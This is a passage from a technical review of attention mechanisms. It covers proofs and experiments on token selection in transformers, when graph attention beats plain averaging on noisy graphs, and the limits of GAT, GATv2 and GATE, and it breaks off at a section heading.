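In *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025) study text classification and let training change the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens. Each training text contains exactly one token that occurs only in that text's class. Every other token occurs equally often in both classes. One gradient step moves each embedding along the output direction in proportion to the difference in how often its token occurs in the two classes. The researchers then freeze the embeddings and train only the scoring vector. If the scoring vector's direction settles, the vector gives the predictive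 token the top score in every text.

The theorem requires no minimum signal strength, but it does require a very large first step and an enormous number of dimensions. For ten texts of ten tokens, the stated bound exceeds $10^{89}$ dimensions. Irrelevant tokens may also tie for the top score unless selecting only the predictive tokens gives a clearly larger margin than any other selection. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining a mechanism than as a guarantee for real models. Trained networks also gave higher scores to words that occurred mostly in positive or mostly in negative reviews when tested on IMDB film reviews and Yelp business reviews, so the mechanism does seem to be real.

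Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Benign Overfitting in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism*, add a confusing token and some wrong labels. One token contains a strong signal for the true class, another contains a weak signal for the opposite class, and the rest contain weak correct signals or only noise. The output weights are fixed in advance and already respond correctly to the class signals, so training changes only the attention. The results depend on the signal-to-noise ratio $\text{SNR} = \|\mu\|/(\sigma\sqrt{d})$, where $\|\mu\|$ is the length of the signal, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise and $d$ the number of dimensions. With $n$ training examples, there are three cases:

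- If $\text{SNR}^2$ is much larger than $1/n$, attention selects the relevant token even in mislabelled examples. The network gets those training labels "wrong" but predicts new examples well.
- If $\text{SNR}^2$ is much smaller than $1/n$ but still at least of order $d^{-1/4}$, attention selects the confusing token in mislabelled examples and the relevant token in new ones. This is benign overfitting, since the network fits every wrong label without losing accuracy on new examples. Good accuracy on new examples can take exponentially longer to appear than a good fit to the training data.
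- If $\text{SNR}^2$ is much smaller than $d^{-1/2}$, chance similarities between noise vectors dominate, and attention struggles to learn which tokens are relevant.

In a simulation of the last case, with 20 training examples and a fifth of the labels wrong, the network fitted all the training labels but scored only 87% on new examples. For some mislabelled examples, it had selected tokens of pure noise that happened to fit the wrong label, so perfect training accuracy was no evidence that attention had found the right tokens.

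### Why the proofs and the graph failures are compatible

The proofs depend on how training starts. Barnfield and colleagues start from exactly equal weights, and Sakamoto and Sato require nearly equal ones. *Implicit Bias and Fast Convergence Rates for Self-attention* (2024) starts from small random values so that the best token in each input begins with a nearly equal share. *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention* (2024) assumes that training starts with no preference between tokens and that the initial error is below a limit, which it is when the best token is sufficiently better than the others. Under less favourable conditions, *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (2023) finds that gradient descent often settles on a token that is only locally best. It guarantees that training finds the best token from any start when there is a single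 input.

Starting values cannot be the whole explanation, because small ones did not fix the problem in graph networks. Knyazev and colleagues found that unsupervised attention needed larger random starting values to have any chance of succeeding on COLORS, and even then it was unlikely to succeed. Small values worked better only with full or weak supervision.

The task probably matters as well. In the theoretical models, the relevant token's features indicate the class, so shifting weight to that token directly improves the output. COLORS requires a count, which the weighted sum alone cannot provide, so the network must use something else, such as the number of nodes that pass the cut-off. That number changes in jumps, so a small improvement in the scores usually leaves it unchanged and provides no gradient to learn from.

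The graph tests were also harder to pass. Sakamoto and Sato, like Barnfield and colleagues, measure errors on new examples from the training distribution, and the classifier only has to get the sign of the output right. The hardest COLORS test required an exact count on graphs whose size and colours both differed from those in the training data.

Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues also define importance by the training data, counting a token as important if it occurs more often in one class. A distractor that predicts the label during training would meet this definition, so the same mechanism that finds a useful word would also select the misleading base graphs described earlier.

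### A subject-verb test with distractor nouns

A small language experiment shows that training can fail even when the training data contain many distractors. In *Attention by Synchronization in Coupled Oscillator Networks*, Pasqualetti and Guo (2026) trained transformers on 40,000 artificial sentences such as "The keys on the table are", where the verb must agree with "keys", not "table". In the hard test sentences, the subject and the distractor noun differ in number, so a network that relies on the distractor will choose the wrong verb.

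The researchers analysed five training runs of a very small transformer with softmax attention, one layer and one head, varying only the random seed. Four runs reached at least 94% accuracy on hard sentences, and the fifth reached 78%. When the fifth network was wrong, the verb gave the distractor 0.08 more attention weight than the subject. When the other four were wrong, the verb still gave the subject 0.23 more than the distractor. Many of these remaining errors were narrow, and the sentences were also hard because subjects such as "fish" and "deer" have the same form in the singular and the plural.

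One bad run in five could be an accident, but in a larger comparison, 12 of 50 softmax runs scored below 85% on the hard sentences. The proposed alternative, which computes attention weights from simulated oscillators that settle into a stable pattern, failed in 3 of 50 runs. At a higher learning rate, doubling the training time did not remove the softmax failures, which resembles the lack of recovery on COLORS. But a transformer with two layers, two heads and twice the width reached 98% accuracy with either kind of attention, so the problem may be much rarer in larger models, at least on a task this simple.

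### When training contains no distractors

Even when training works as intended, attention sometimes selects a distractor because nothing in the training data ruled it out. For example, in *Deep Object-Centric Representations for Generalizable Robot Learning*, Devin, Abbeel and colleagues (2017) taught a robot to pour from a bottle into a brown mug. An existing vision network proposed regions of the camera image that might contain objects, and a softmax over learned scores chose among them. The researchers trained the scores to predict the arm's movements in demonstrations where the brown mug was the only mug.

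The learned attention selected mugs in general. This helped when the robot had to pour into mugs of other colours, but when the task was to pour only into the brown mug, the attention tended to select a nearby pink one, and the robot succeeded only 50% of the time. Attending to any mug and attending only to the brown mug had produced the same results during training, so reducing the training error did not favour the narrower rule.

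Devin and colleagues then added six demonstrations with the pink mug in the scene. Because the pink mug's position did not help predict the arm's movements, training shifted attention to features specific to the brown mug. The robot then chose correctly every time, both with the pink mug and with a black and white one that had not appeared in the demonstrations. Training with some distractors can therefore help with similar new ones, although a test with a few mugs cannot show how far this extends.

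The noisy digits pose much the same problem, because their background patches became distractors only at test time.

### Recent work on supervised attention

More recent methods also give attention its own training signal. In *Causal-Based Supervision of Attention in Graph Neural Network*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) do this for graph attention, which assigns weights to edges. They estimate the direct causal effect of the attention weights on the prediction and train the network to increase it. Like the node-removal method, this needs no labels for relevance. Wang and colleagues report faster training and better performance on standard datasets. However, attention can have a large effect on the prediction without improving it, so the method still depends on the task's labels to separate useful neighbours from misleading ones.

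Direct supervision is easiest when the answer shows which part of the input is relevant. *V2P* (2025) trains models to find the place on a computer screen that matches an instruction, so the correct answer identifies the target region. An extra loss penalises attention to patches outside that region, weighting each patch by how quickly the target's weight would fall if the patch's score rose. This rate is $A_k A_i$, where $A_k$ is the target's attention weight and $A_i$ is the other patch's. A button with weight 0.3 therefore counts 30 times as much as a piece of background with weight 0.01. The loss thus focuses training on the strongest distractors, which can be very harmful while barely lowering the AUC.

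For most tasks, someone still has to decide what counts as relevant, and attention weights may not identify it reliably. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) notes that earlier studies disagree about whether attention in self-driving models identifies the objects that matter. It therefore compares several attention-based measures with a counterfactual reference, which estimates relevance from how the model's behaviour would change if the scene were different. Knyazev and colleagues used the same basic idea when they removed nodes to create training targets.

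## When does attention beat plain averaging over noisy neighbours?

Attention beats plain averaging when many of a node's neighbours belong to the wrong class and the node features are clear enough to show which ones. When the features are noisy but the graph is fairly reliable, plain averaging does better, and attention can add errors. Most of the evidence comes from proofs about random graphs in which researchers control both kinds of noise. They also design the attention rules by hand, often using the true class averages, so the proofs show whether good attention weights exist but not whether training would find them.

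### The contextual stochastic block model

Most of this work uses the contextual stochastic block model, a random graph with random node features. Its $n$ nodes fall into two classes of roughly equal size. The model joins two nodes with probability $p$ if they are in the same class and with probability $q$ if they aren't. Each node's feature is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, centred on $+\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other. Features can have many dimensions, but one is enough to follow the arguments. The task is to classify each node from its own feature and those of its neighbours.

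Ma and colleagues define structure noise as $(p+q)/(p-q)$ and feature noise as $\sigma/\mu$. If edges within a class are three times as likely as edges between classes, structure noise is 2. At a ratio of 6:5 it is 11, and it grows without limit as $q$ approaches $p$, the point at which edges carry no information about class.

Plain averaging weakens the class signal but also reduces the noise. Neighbours from the other class cancel part of the signal, which leaves $\frac{p-q}{p+q}\mu$. Random errors also partly cancel, so an average over $k$ neighbours has a noise level of $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$. If a node has 75 neighbours in its own class and 25 in the other, averaging keeps half of the signal and a tenth of the noise, so the signal-to-noise ratio is five times that of a single feature. With 60 and 50 neighbours, averaging keeps about 9.1% of the signal and 9.5% of the noise, so the ratio is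 slightly lower than that of the node's own feature.

Researchers still regularly use the block model, for example in *Statistical physics analysis of graph neural networks* (2025) and in *Gating and Learnable Temperature for Graph Attention Mechanisms* (2026), which studies ways to repair unreliable attention scores. The model is much simpler than a real network, and the main proofs require the number of neighbours per node to grow at least as fast as $\log^2 n$. Many real graphs are sparser than that.

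### Clear features make the graph unnecessary

Fountoulakis, Levi and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Attention Retrospective*, asked when attention can tell edges within a class from edges between classes. For a node with feature $x_i$ and a neighbour with feature $x_j$, their scoring rule simplifies to

$$s_{ij} = R \cdot \text{sign}(x_i x_j) \cdot \min(|x_i|, |x_j|)$$

where $R$ sets how strongly attention acts. The score is positive if the two features have the same sign and negative otherwise. The original graph attention network cannot reproduce this rule, because it scores a pair by a weighted sum of the two features. Any change that raises the score for two positive features lowers it for two negative ones. A scoring network with two layers avoids the problem.

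If $\mu$ is much larger than $\sigma\sqrt{\log n}$, this rule separates the two kinds of edge almost perfectly. Neighbours in the node's own class share nearly all the weight equally, and the network classifies every node correctly however many misleading edges the graph contains. (If most edges join different classes, the rule works with its sign reversed.)

However, when features are this clear, the graph isn't needed to identify the classes. Fountoulakis and colleagues show that, in the same conditions, the sign of each node's own feature is enough to classify every node correctly. With 1,000 nodes, $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ is about $3.7\sigma$, and a node whose class average is that far from zero has a feature with the wrong sign only about once in 10,000 cases. Attention therefore beats averaging here mainly by undoing the harm that using the graph causes.

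When $\mu$ is closer to $\sigma$, no attention mechanism that scores edges from the two node features can reliably tell edges between classes from edges within them. Even the best possible classifier misjudges at least a fraction $2\,\Phi_c(\mu/\sigma)^2$ of the edges between classes, where $\Phi_c(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. This bound is 5% at $\mu = \sigma$ and 19% at $\mu = \sigma/2$. Simple rules do much worse. One that checks only whether the signs agree would misjudge about 27% of these edges at $\mu = \sigma$.

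Fountoulakis and colleagues also prove that the original graph attention network's weights become roughly uniform in this case. For almost every node, at least 90% of the neighbours in each class receive a weight within a constant factor of $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of neighbours. The weights can still differ noticeably, but the differences mostly reflect noise.

Even with perfect knowledge of the edges, a network that averages only over neighbours in the right class still has to separate $+\mu$ from $-\mu$ using noisy features. If $\mu$ is small enough relative to $\sigma$, given the number of neighbours, it will misclassify some nodes.

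Better edge information still helps considerably. In *On Classification Thresholds for Graph Attention with Edge Features*, Fountoulakis, He and colleagues (2022) gave each edge a feature independent of the node features and computed attention scores from it. If the edge features clearly separate the two kinds of edge, attention can classify every node with a $\mu$ smaller than averaging needs by a factor of $(p+q)/|p-q|$, or 11 at a ratio of 6:5. If the edge features are noisy, most weights are again close to uniform and attention has no advantage over averaging. The number of misleading edges was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the quality of the edge features.

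### Ignoring a useless graph

When the edges carry little information, attention can instead rely on the node's own feature. Graph attention normally counts a node among its own neighbours. Under the scoring rule above, no neighbour can score higher than the node itself, and neighbours with the opposite sign always score lower. A large enough $R$ therefore gives opposite-sign neighbours almost no weight, so the output has the same sign as the node's own feature.

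This makes attention as accurate as the best linear classifier that ignores the graph. Setting $R$ to zero gives every neighbour the same weight, which is plain averaging. With the right choice of $R$, attention is therefore at least as accurate as the better of these two methods. If $p = q$, averaging mixes the classes completely, but attention can still classify 84% of nodes correctly at $\mu = \sigma$, the same share as without the graph.

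This is a real but limited form of robustness to structure noise. $R$ has to be chosen or learned, and the right value depends on whether the graph or the features are more reliable. In their experiments, Fountoulakis and colleagues set the parameters by hand, including the direction between the two class averages. They ran the same tests on citation networks after using the true labels to move the class averages closer together or further apart. The attention weights separated the edges well when the averages were far apart and became nearly uniform when the averages were close together.

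### How much class signal attention keeps

Ma and colleagues study an even simpler rule. A neighbour scores $t$ if its feature has the same sign as the node's own and $-t$ if it has the opposite sign. Here $t$ is the attention intensity, and $t = 0$ gives plain averaging. The two scores differ by $2t$, so at $t = 1$ a same-sign neighbour gets $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the weight of an opposite-sign one.

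Suppose first that the features are accurate enough for the signs to identify every neighbour's class. After one layer, the average signal is

$$\mu' = \frac{p e^{t} - q e^{-t}}{p e^{t} + q e^{-t}}\,\mu$$

The numerator is the weighted contribution of the node's own class minus that of the other class, and the denominator is the sum of all the weights before normalisation. The noise also depends on $t$. For a node with $a$ neighbours in its own class and $b$ in the other, the variance after one layer is

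$$(\sigma')^2 = \frac{a e^{2t} + b e^{-2t}}{(a e^{t} + b e^{-t})^2}\,\sigma^2$$

At a ratio of 6:5, a node might have 60 neighbours in its own class and 50 in the other. The formulas then give these values:

| Attention intensity $t$ | Weight on the other class | Class signal kept | Noise left | Change in signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 9% | 0.095σ | × 0.95 |
| 1 | 10% | 80% | 0.117σ | × 6.8 |
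| 2 | 1.5% | 97% | 0.127σ | × 7.6 |
| Very large | 0% | 100% | 0.129σ | × 7.7 |

Raising $t$ from 0 to 1 makes the result about seven times clearer, and raising it further adds little. The noise rises slightly with $t$ because attention averages over about 60 neighbours instead of 110, but the gain in signal far outweighs this.

The difference in signal grows over several layers. After four layers, plain averaging would keep less than 0.01% of the class signal, while attention at $t = 2$ would keep about 88%. This loss under plain averaging is an example of over-smoothing, in which repeated averaging makes all nodes look alike. Ma and colleagues prove that a sufficiently high attention intensity prevents over-smoothing in the block model, again assuming very clear features.

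### Why noisy features turn attention against itself

The example changes when a node's own feature is unreliable. Suppose $\mu = \sigma$, so 16% of nodes have a feature with the wrong sign, and consider a node in the positive class with 192 neighbours in its own class and 64 in the other. Plain averaging halves the signal but reduces the noise to one sixteenth. The expected average is therefore eight standard deviations above zero, so averaging almost never gets the class wrong.

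With $t = 1$, the result depends on the sign of the node's own feature. If it is positive, attention raises the weight of neighbours with positive features, and the output is about $+1.1\mu$. If it is negative, and therefore misleading, attention raises the weight of neighbours with negative features, and the output is about $-0.5\mu$. The network therefore misclassifies nearly all of the 16% of nodes whose own features are misleading, even though three quarters of their neighbours could have corrected them.

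More neighbours wouldn't help. Averaging works because the neighbours' errors are independent and partly cancel, but here the node's own error affects every weight in the sum. This explains the formula that Ma and colleagues derive for very noisy features, in which the variance after one layer has the form

$$(\sigma')^2 \approx \left( c_1 (e^{t} - e^{-t})^2 + \frac{c_2}{n(p+q)} \right)\sigma^2$$

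with positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. The second term shrinks as nodes gain neighbours. The first depends only on the attention intensity and disappears only at $t = 0$. If the features were pure noise and a node had very many neighbours, $t = 1$ would give an output of about $+0.6\sigma$ or $-0.6\sigma$, depending on nothing but the sign of its own feature.

Ma and colleagues compared their sign rule with the less abrupt rule from Fountoulakis and colleagues on three citation networks, with one attention layer in each model. The sign rule was more accurate when the class averages were far apart, but the older rule did better when they were close together. The likely reason is that the sign rule treats a feature of 0.01 the same as a feature of 10, while the older rule gives a score near zero whenever either feature is near zero, so it stays close to averaging in uncertain cases.

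### The condition for attention to help

Ma and colleagues summarise their findings by saying that attention helps when structure noise exceeds feature noise and can hurt in the opposite case. This is a useful rule of thumb, but their formal result covers only extreme cases as the graph grows:

- Attention helps if structure noise grows without limit while feature noise shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{\log n}$. A higher intensity is then always better.
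- Attention does not help if feature noise grows without limit while structure noise stays bounded. Plain averaging is then the better choice.

The cases in between are less certain. If feature noise and structure noise are both high, probably no method will do well, and if both are low, attention and averaging both succeed. The researchers conjecture that a small $t$ might help when feature noise is low but not extremely low and structure noise is moderate.

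Comparing the two noise levels directly can give the wrong answer because it ignores the number of neighbours. Suppose structure noise is 11 and feature noise is 1, which ought to favour attention. A node with 600 neighbours in its own class and 500 in the other still has the 6:5 ratio. Averaging leaves only 9% of the signal, but that is three times the remaining noise, so it gets the class right about 99.9% of the time. The sign rule at $t = 1$ follows the node's own feature and is right about 84% of the time. With 60 and 50 neighbours instead, averaging would be right about 83% of the time, almost the same as the sign rule.

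### Tests on synthetic graphs and citation networks

Ma and colleagues tested these predictions on synthetic graphs with 3,000 nodes, averaging each result over 100 trials. In the test with high structure noise, the ratio of $p$ to $q$ ranged from 3:2 down to 2.1:2, and $\mu$ was about $5.7\sigma$. In a four-layer network, accuracy rose with attention intensity and rose most on the graphs with the most structure noise.

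That agrees with the theory, but the earlier objection about clear features also applies here. At $\mu = 5.7\sigma$, a node's own feature has the wrong sign less than once in 100 million cases. A classifier that ignored the graph would have been essentially perfect, so this test does not show that attention extracts anything useful from the neighbours.

In the test with high feature noise, $p$ was three times $q$ and $\mu$ was $0.2\sigma$, $0.5\sigma$ or $\sigma$. A three-layer network's accuracy fell as attention intensity rose. Although the graph was useful in this test, attention gave lower accuracy than averaging.

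The researchers then used Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, three networks in which the nodes are scientific papers, the edges are citations and the classes are topics. They added random noise to the features and compared two-layer networks. Graph attention was more accurate than graph convolution at low noise but fell behind as the noise increased. This is good evidence that the pattern extends beyond the block model, especially because these graphs don't meet the assumptions of the proofs. For example, papers in Cora have about 4 neighbours on average, whereas $\log^2 n$ is about 62. The researchers added the noise to the whole of each dataset, so we can't infer much from these results about noise that appears only at test time.

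Learned attention did better on ogbn-arxiv, a larger citation network with about 169,000 papers in 40 classes. Ma and colleagues trained GATv2, a version of graph attention with a more flexible scoring function. It clearly helped when structure noise was high and feature noise was low. In the reverse case, it did about as well as graph convolution rather than worse. The researchers examined the nine nodes with the most neighbours and found almost uniform attention weights, so training had largely reduced attention to plain averaging. The fixed sign rule has no parameters that would allow this.

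The result covers only nine nodes, the ones for which averaging works best, but it suggests that some of the harm predicted in theory comes from fixing the attention intensity. It is harder to determine whether training can also push the weights of irrelevant neighbours to zero.

### Averaging first and attending later

When attention fails because the features are noisy, one remedy is to clean the features before computing attention scores. Ma and colleagues do this with a hybrid network that uses plain averaging in its early layers and attention in its later ones. In their theorem, a single attention layer classifies every node correctly if $\mu/\sigma$ is much larger than $\sqrt{\log n}$. For the hybrid, the ratio only has to be much larger than $\sqrt{\log n}/\sqrt[3]{n}$, provided that structure noise is moderate. With a million nodes, this lowers the scale of the requirement by a factor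 of 100.

The theorem's proof uses averaging until the signal-to-noise ratio is well above $\sqrt{\log n}$ and only then applies attention. By that point, the signs of the averaged features would already be enough to classify every node, so the theorem doesn't prove that the attention layer contributes anything.

The experimental evidence for combining averaging with attention is stronger. In a synthetic test, Ma and colleagues set the attention intensity $t$ to 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 5 in four successive layers. This hybrid was more accurate than either four layers of averaging or four layers with $t = 5$, particularly when the features were noisy. It reached perfect accuracy once $\mu$ exceeded about $0.4\sigma$, where a node's own feature identifies its class only about 65% of the time. On Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, a hybrid with one averaging layer and one attention layer stayed accurate at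 every noise level tested.

Javaloy, Sánchez-Martín and colleagues (2022) had already proposed a related method in *Learnable Graph Convolutional Attention Networks*. Their convolved attention layer uses averaged features only to compute the scores, then applies the resulting weights to the original features. They analysed a version of the block model with three groups, centred on $-\mu$, 0 and $+\mu$, where the task is to separate the middle group from the other two. One layer of attention can solve this task if the groups are far enough apart, but one layer of averaging cannot.

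Computing the scores from averaged features reduces the distance that attention needs by a factor of

$$|p-q|\sqrt{\frac{n}{p+2q}}$$

With 10,000 nodes, $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.1$, this is about 48. Raising $q$ to 0.49 adds more of the misleading edges that make attention attractive, but it also lowers the factor to about 0.8, so averaging first makes the task harder. Their simulations followed the same pattern. When $\mu = \sigma$, ordinary attention failed at every value of $q$, but convolved attention classified every node correctly when $q$ was low. When the groups were far apart, ordinary attention classified every node correctly at every value of $q$, while convolved attention became less accurate at high $q$.

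The differences were smaller on real data. Javaloy and colleagues compared trained networks on six datasets, including co-purchased products, GitHub users and physics co-authors. Graph convolution was at least as accurate as the original form of graph attention on all six, but the largest gap was 1.1 points. Convolved attention was within 0.4 points of graph convolution on every dataset. They also proposed a layer with two extra learned numbers, which control the strength of attention and how much averaging precedes it. Training these numbers selects among the three methods in each layer, so users don't have to guess in advance which kind of noise is worse.

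### Selecting on one half of the features and averaging the other

*Graph Attention Network for Node Regression on Random Geometric Graphs* (Laha, Liu and Austern, 2026) makes the strongest theoretical case for attention under substantial feature noise. The task is to predict a number for each node instead of its class. Every node has a hidden vector $x_i$ with $d$ entries, and the target is a weighted sum of those entries plus random error. The network receives only $z_i = x_i + \eta_i$, where $\eta_i$ is noise whose variance per feature stays constant as the graph grows.

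The graph has two kinds of edge. Genuine edges join nodes whose hidden vectors point in similar directions, as measured by their dot product. Random edges join nodes regardless of their features and may greatly outnumber the genuine ones. Averaging over genuine neighbours would help recover $x_i$, but the random neighbours are distractors.

The attention rule uses weights of zero or one before normalisation:

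1. Split every observed vector $z_i$ into two halves.
2. For each neighbour, compute the dot product between its first half and the node's first half. Keep the neighbour if the result is above a threshold.
3. Average the second halves of the neighbours that remain.
4. Repeat the process with the halves swapped, then join and rescale the two averages to form a cleaned version of $x_i$.
5. Fit an ordinary linear regression to the cleaned vectors.

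The split prevents a node's own noise from biasing the average. If we selected and averaged neighbours using the same features, a random neighbour would pass the test when its vector happened to resemble $z_i$, including the noise in $z_i$. The average of many such neighbours would be biased towards $z_i$, so it would reproduce the node's own noise instead of removing it. The sign rule failed for the same reason, because a node with a misleading feature was reinforced by neighbours with the same error.

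With the split, a random neighbour may be selected because the first half of its hidden vector resembles the node's, but its second half is unrelated to the node's. These second halves point in all directions, so they tend to cancel. Genuine neighbours have hidden vectors that are similar to the node's overall, so selecting on the first half still favours useful information in the second.

The selection can be fairly weak. Laha and colleagues simulated graphs with 30,000 nodes and 250 features. With the noise as strong as the signal, a typical setting implies roughly 240 genuine and 1,760 random neighbours per node. The test would pass slightly more than half of the genuine neighbours and about 20% of the random ones, raising the genuine share only from about 12% to 28%. Much therefore depends on the remaining distractors cancelling out. In these simulations, regression on the cleaned vectors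 estimated the true coefficients much more accurately than regression on the noisy features.

As the graph grows, the theory gives a clear separation between the two approaches. Under certain limits on the number of features and random edges, the error of the attention method falls to the unavoidable random error in the targets, whose variance is $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. If random edges dominate, any network with a fixed number of averaging layers has a mean squared error of at least

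$$\sigma_\varepsilon^2 + \frac{\sigma_x^2\sigma_\eta^2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_\eta^2}\|\beta\|^2$$

where $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_\eta^2$ are the variances of the hidden features and the noise, and $\beta$ contains the true coefficients. The second term is exactly the extra error of the best prediction from a node's own noisy features. Averaging over the graph therefore gives no lasting benefit, and more layers of averaging don't change this.

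This is consistent with the finding that attention fails when features are noisy. Each feature is noisy, but the rule combines many of them, and the model creates genuine edges only between nodes with unusually similar hidden vectors. As the graph grows, the similarity required for an edge slowly increases, which makes genuine neighbours easier to recognise. More feature noise lowers the number of random edges the method can tolerate.

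The rule's threshold uses the variance of the hidden features and the similarity required for a genuine edge, which might not be known in practice. The rule also needs many neighbours to work well, so in tests on real graphs of products, papers and Reddit posts, Laha and colleagues applied it only to nodes with many neighbours and used graph convolution for the rest. They generated the targets and added feature noise and random edges. On the well-connected nodes, the rule had lower error than graph convolution and than regression without the graph, and its advantage over graph convolution grew with feature noise. A graph attention network trained in the usual way had even lower error, without needing to treat nodes with few neighbours separately.

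## Can a trained graph attention network give irrelevant neighbours no weight?

Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so a trained graph attention network can at best give irrelevant neighbours negligible weight. Training often fails to achieve this, even when the features show clearly which neighbours are irrelevant. The scoring function in the original graph attention network cannot express the right weights for many graphs. GATv2 removes that limit, but when it has several layers, training can still leave irrelevant neighbours with too much weight.

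### One ranking for every node

The original network transforms the features $h_i$ of a node and $h_j$ of its neighbour with a learned matrix $W$, joins the two results and multiplies them by a learned vector $a$. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021), in *How Attentive Are Graph Attention Networks?*, split $a$ into a half that applies to the node and a half that applies to the neighbour, which gives

$$s_{ij} = \text{LeakyReLU}(a_1^T W h_i + a_2^T W h_j)$$

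LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small positive slope, such as 0.2, so it never reverses the order of two numbers. The first term is the same for all of node $i$'s neighbours, so their order depends only on the second term, which doesn't involve node $i$. If neighbour A scores higher than neighbour B for one node, it does so for every node connected to both. Brody and colleagues call this static attention.

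The node's own features can change only how evenly the weights are spread. Suppose the second term is 2 for A and 0 for B. If a node's first term is 1, the scores are 3 and 1, a margin of 2. If its first term is −3, the sums are −1 and −3, which LeakyReLU shrinks to −0.2 and −0.6, a margin of 0.4. The weights are more even in the second case, but no first term can give B more weight than A.

The original graph attention network ranks neighbours in the same order for every node, which causes trouble when a neighbour is relevant to one node and a distractor for another. The top-ranked neighbour always receives at least an equal share of the attention, which is 10% among ten candidates. The network also cannot make two connected nodes ignore each other, because each would have to rank above the other in the same ranking. Extra attention heads help only partly, since each head has its own fixed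 ranking.

A fixed ranking is enough if the same nodes are useful to all the others. According to Brody and colleagues, Veličković has confirmed that he and his co-authors designed the network for the datasets of 2017, such as Cora, where this may have been roughly true.

### Changing the order of operations

GATv2 uses the same ingredients in a different order:

$$s_{ij} = a^T\, \text{LeakyReLU}(W[h_i \,\|\, h_j])$$

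where $\|$ joins two vectors. LeakyReLU now sits between the two learned steps, so they no longer collapse into a single weighted sum. With enough hidden units, this small network can approximate any continuous scoring function. Brody and colleagues prove that, for any assignment of one preferred neighbour to each node, some setting of the parameters gives every node's preferred neighbour the top score. They call this dynamic attention.

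For example, suppose each node has one feature $x$, and two hidden units compute LeakyReLU$(x_i - x_j)$ and LeakyReLU$(x_j - x_i)$. With a slope of 0.2, their sum is $0.8|x_i - x_j|$. If both units have an attention parameter of $-c$, with $c > 0$, the score is $-0.8c|x_i - x_j|$. A node's score for itself is then the highest, and a neighbour's score falls as its feature gets further from the node's.

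To test whether networks learn such node-specific rankings in training, Brody and colleagues designed a dictionary-lookup task. Each graph has $k$ "key" nodes, which carry a letter and a number, and $k$ "query" nodes, which carry only a letter. Every query connects to every key, and the network has to output the number paired with the query's letter. The pairings change from graph to graph, so memorising them doesn't help. Each query has one relevant key and $k-1$ distractors, but every key is relevant to some query.

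With one attention head, the original graph attention network could not fit even the training graphs at any size tested. In a graph with ten keys, all ten queries gave the most weight to the same key. With eight heads, the network fit the training graphs but had poor accuracy on new ones. GATv2 reached 100% accuracy on both training and new graphs with a single head, even with 100 keys. GIN, which has no attention, could no longer fit the training data perfectly once there were 20 keys. So training can produce very selective weights, at least in a one-layer task where a single neighbour holds the whole answer and there is no noise.

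### False edges in the training graph

Brody and colleagues also added random edges to two academic graphs, ogbn-arxiv and ogbn-mag, increasing the number of edges by up to half. As they added more, accuracy fell for both the original graph attention network (GAT) and GATv2, but more slowly for GATv2. A version that scored neighbours with dot products, as a transformer does, was also more robust than GAT.

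The false edges were present in training, so the experiment gives no evidence about false edges that first appear at test time. Brody and colleagues hypothesize that GATv2 does better because it can distinguish real edges from false ones. The experiment also compared only attention networks, so plain averaging might have performed just as well.

Attention's advantage over averaging is uneven on clean benchmarks. GATv2 scored 71.9% on ogbn-arxiv, and graph convolution scored 71.7%. On a task of predicting collaborations between researchers, the best GATv2 model scored 42.9, well below the 48.1 of GraphSAGE, which does not use attention. GATv2 beat GraphSAGE, 79.5 to 77.7, on a protein network whose nodes average 597 connections. Brody and colleagues suspect that dynamic attention matters most when there are many neighbours to choose from. This is plausible, but testing it would require varying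 only the number of neighbours.

### Why training struggles to switch off the neighbours

Mustafa and Burkholz (2024) argue in *GATE* that GATv2 has a second problem, which comes from optimisation. They consider nodes that should ignore all their neighbours and rely on their own features. For a node with ten neighbours to keep 99% of the weight, its own score must exceed each neighbour's by about 6.9. Equal weights are much easier to reach, because attention parameters of zero produce them.

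A large margin needs large attention parameters because the hidden units' effects partly cancel. In the one-feature example, take two connected nodes with $x = 1$ and $x = -1$. The first hidden unit lowers the second node's score by $2c$ when attention is computed for the first node, but raises the first node's score by $0.4c$ when attention is computed for the second. The other unit does the reverse, so the margin is only $1.6c$ in each direction, and a margin of 6.9 needs $c \approx 4.3$. Mustafa and Burkholz work through the possible sign patterns and conclude that, in general, a unit that helps one node ignore another makes it harder for the second to ignore the first. They infer that switching off whole neighbourhoods takes many units and large attention parameters.

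A conservation law then restricts how large those parameters can become. Take hidden unit $i$ in layer $l$. Suppose we multiply its incoming weights by some factor and divide both its attention parameter and its outgoing weights by the same factor. The changes cancel, and the network's output stays exactly the same. The error doesn't change in that direction, so gradient descent with very small steps never moves along it. As a result, this quantity keeps its starting value throughout training:

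$$\|W^{l}_{\text{in},i}\|^2 - (a^l_i)^2 - \|W^{l+1}_{\text{out},i}\|^2 = \text{constant}$$

An attention parameter can grow only if the incoming weights grow or the outgoing weights shrink. But those weights also set the scale of the features passing through the network, and a deep network works badly if that scale explodes or vanishes.

We can see why depth matters by adding up the law over all units and layers. The outgoing weights of one layer are the incoming weights of the next, so most terms cancel:

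$$\sum_{l=1}^{L-1}\|a^l\|^2 = \|W^1\|^2 - \|W^L\|^2 + \text{constant}$$

The attention parameters in all layers except the last share a limit on their total size, which depends on how much more the first layer's weights grow than the last layer's. The law doesn't apply to the last layer's attention parameters, so a one-layer network has no such limit. Large attention parameters are also slow to change. For a given change in the surrounding weights, a parameter twice as large changes a quarter as much relative to its size.

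The law is a theorem, but only an informal argument leads from it to the claim that training cannot produce a network that ignores the neighbours. The law holds exactly only for infinitely small steps, and the experiments used Adam, an optimiser that follows it approximately. A wide layer can also spread the task across many units. If 64 hidden units formed 32 pairs like the one in the example, each attention parameter would have to be only about 0.13. The difficulty may therefore lie as much in coordinating many units as in the size of any one parameter.

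### A task that needs no neighbours

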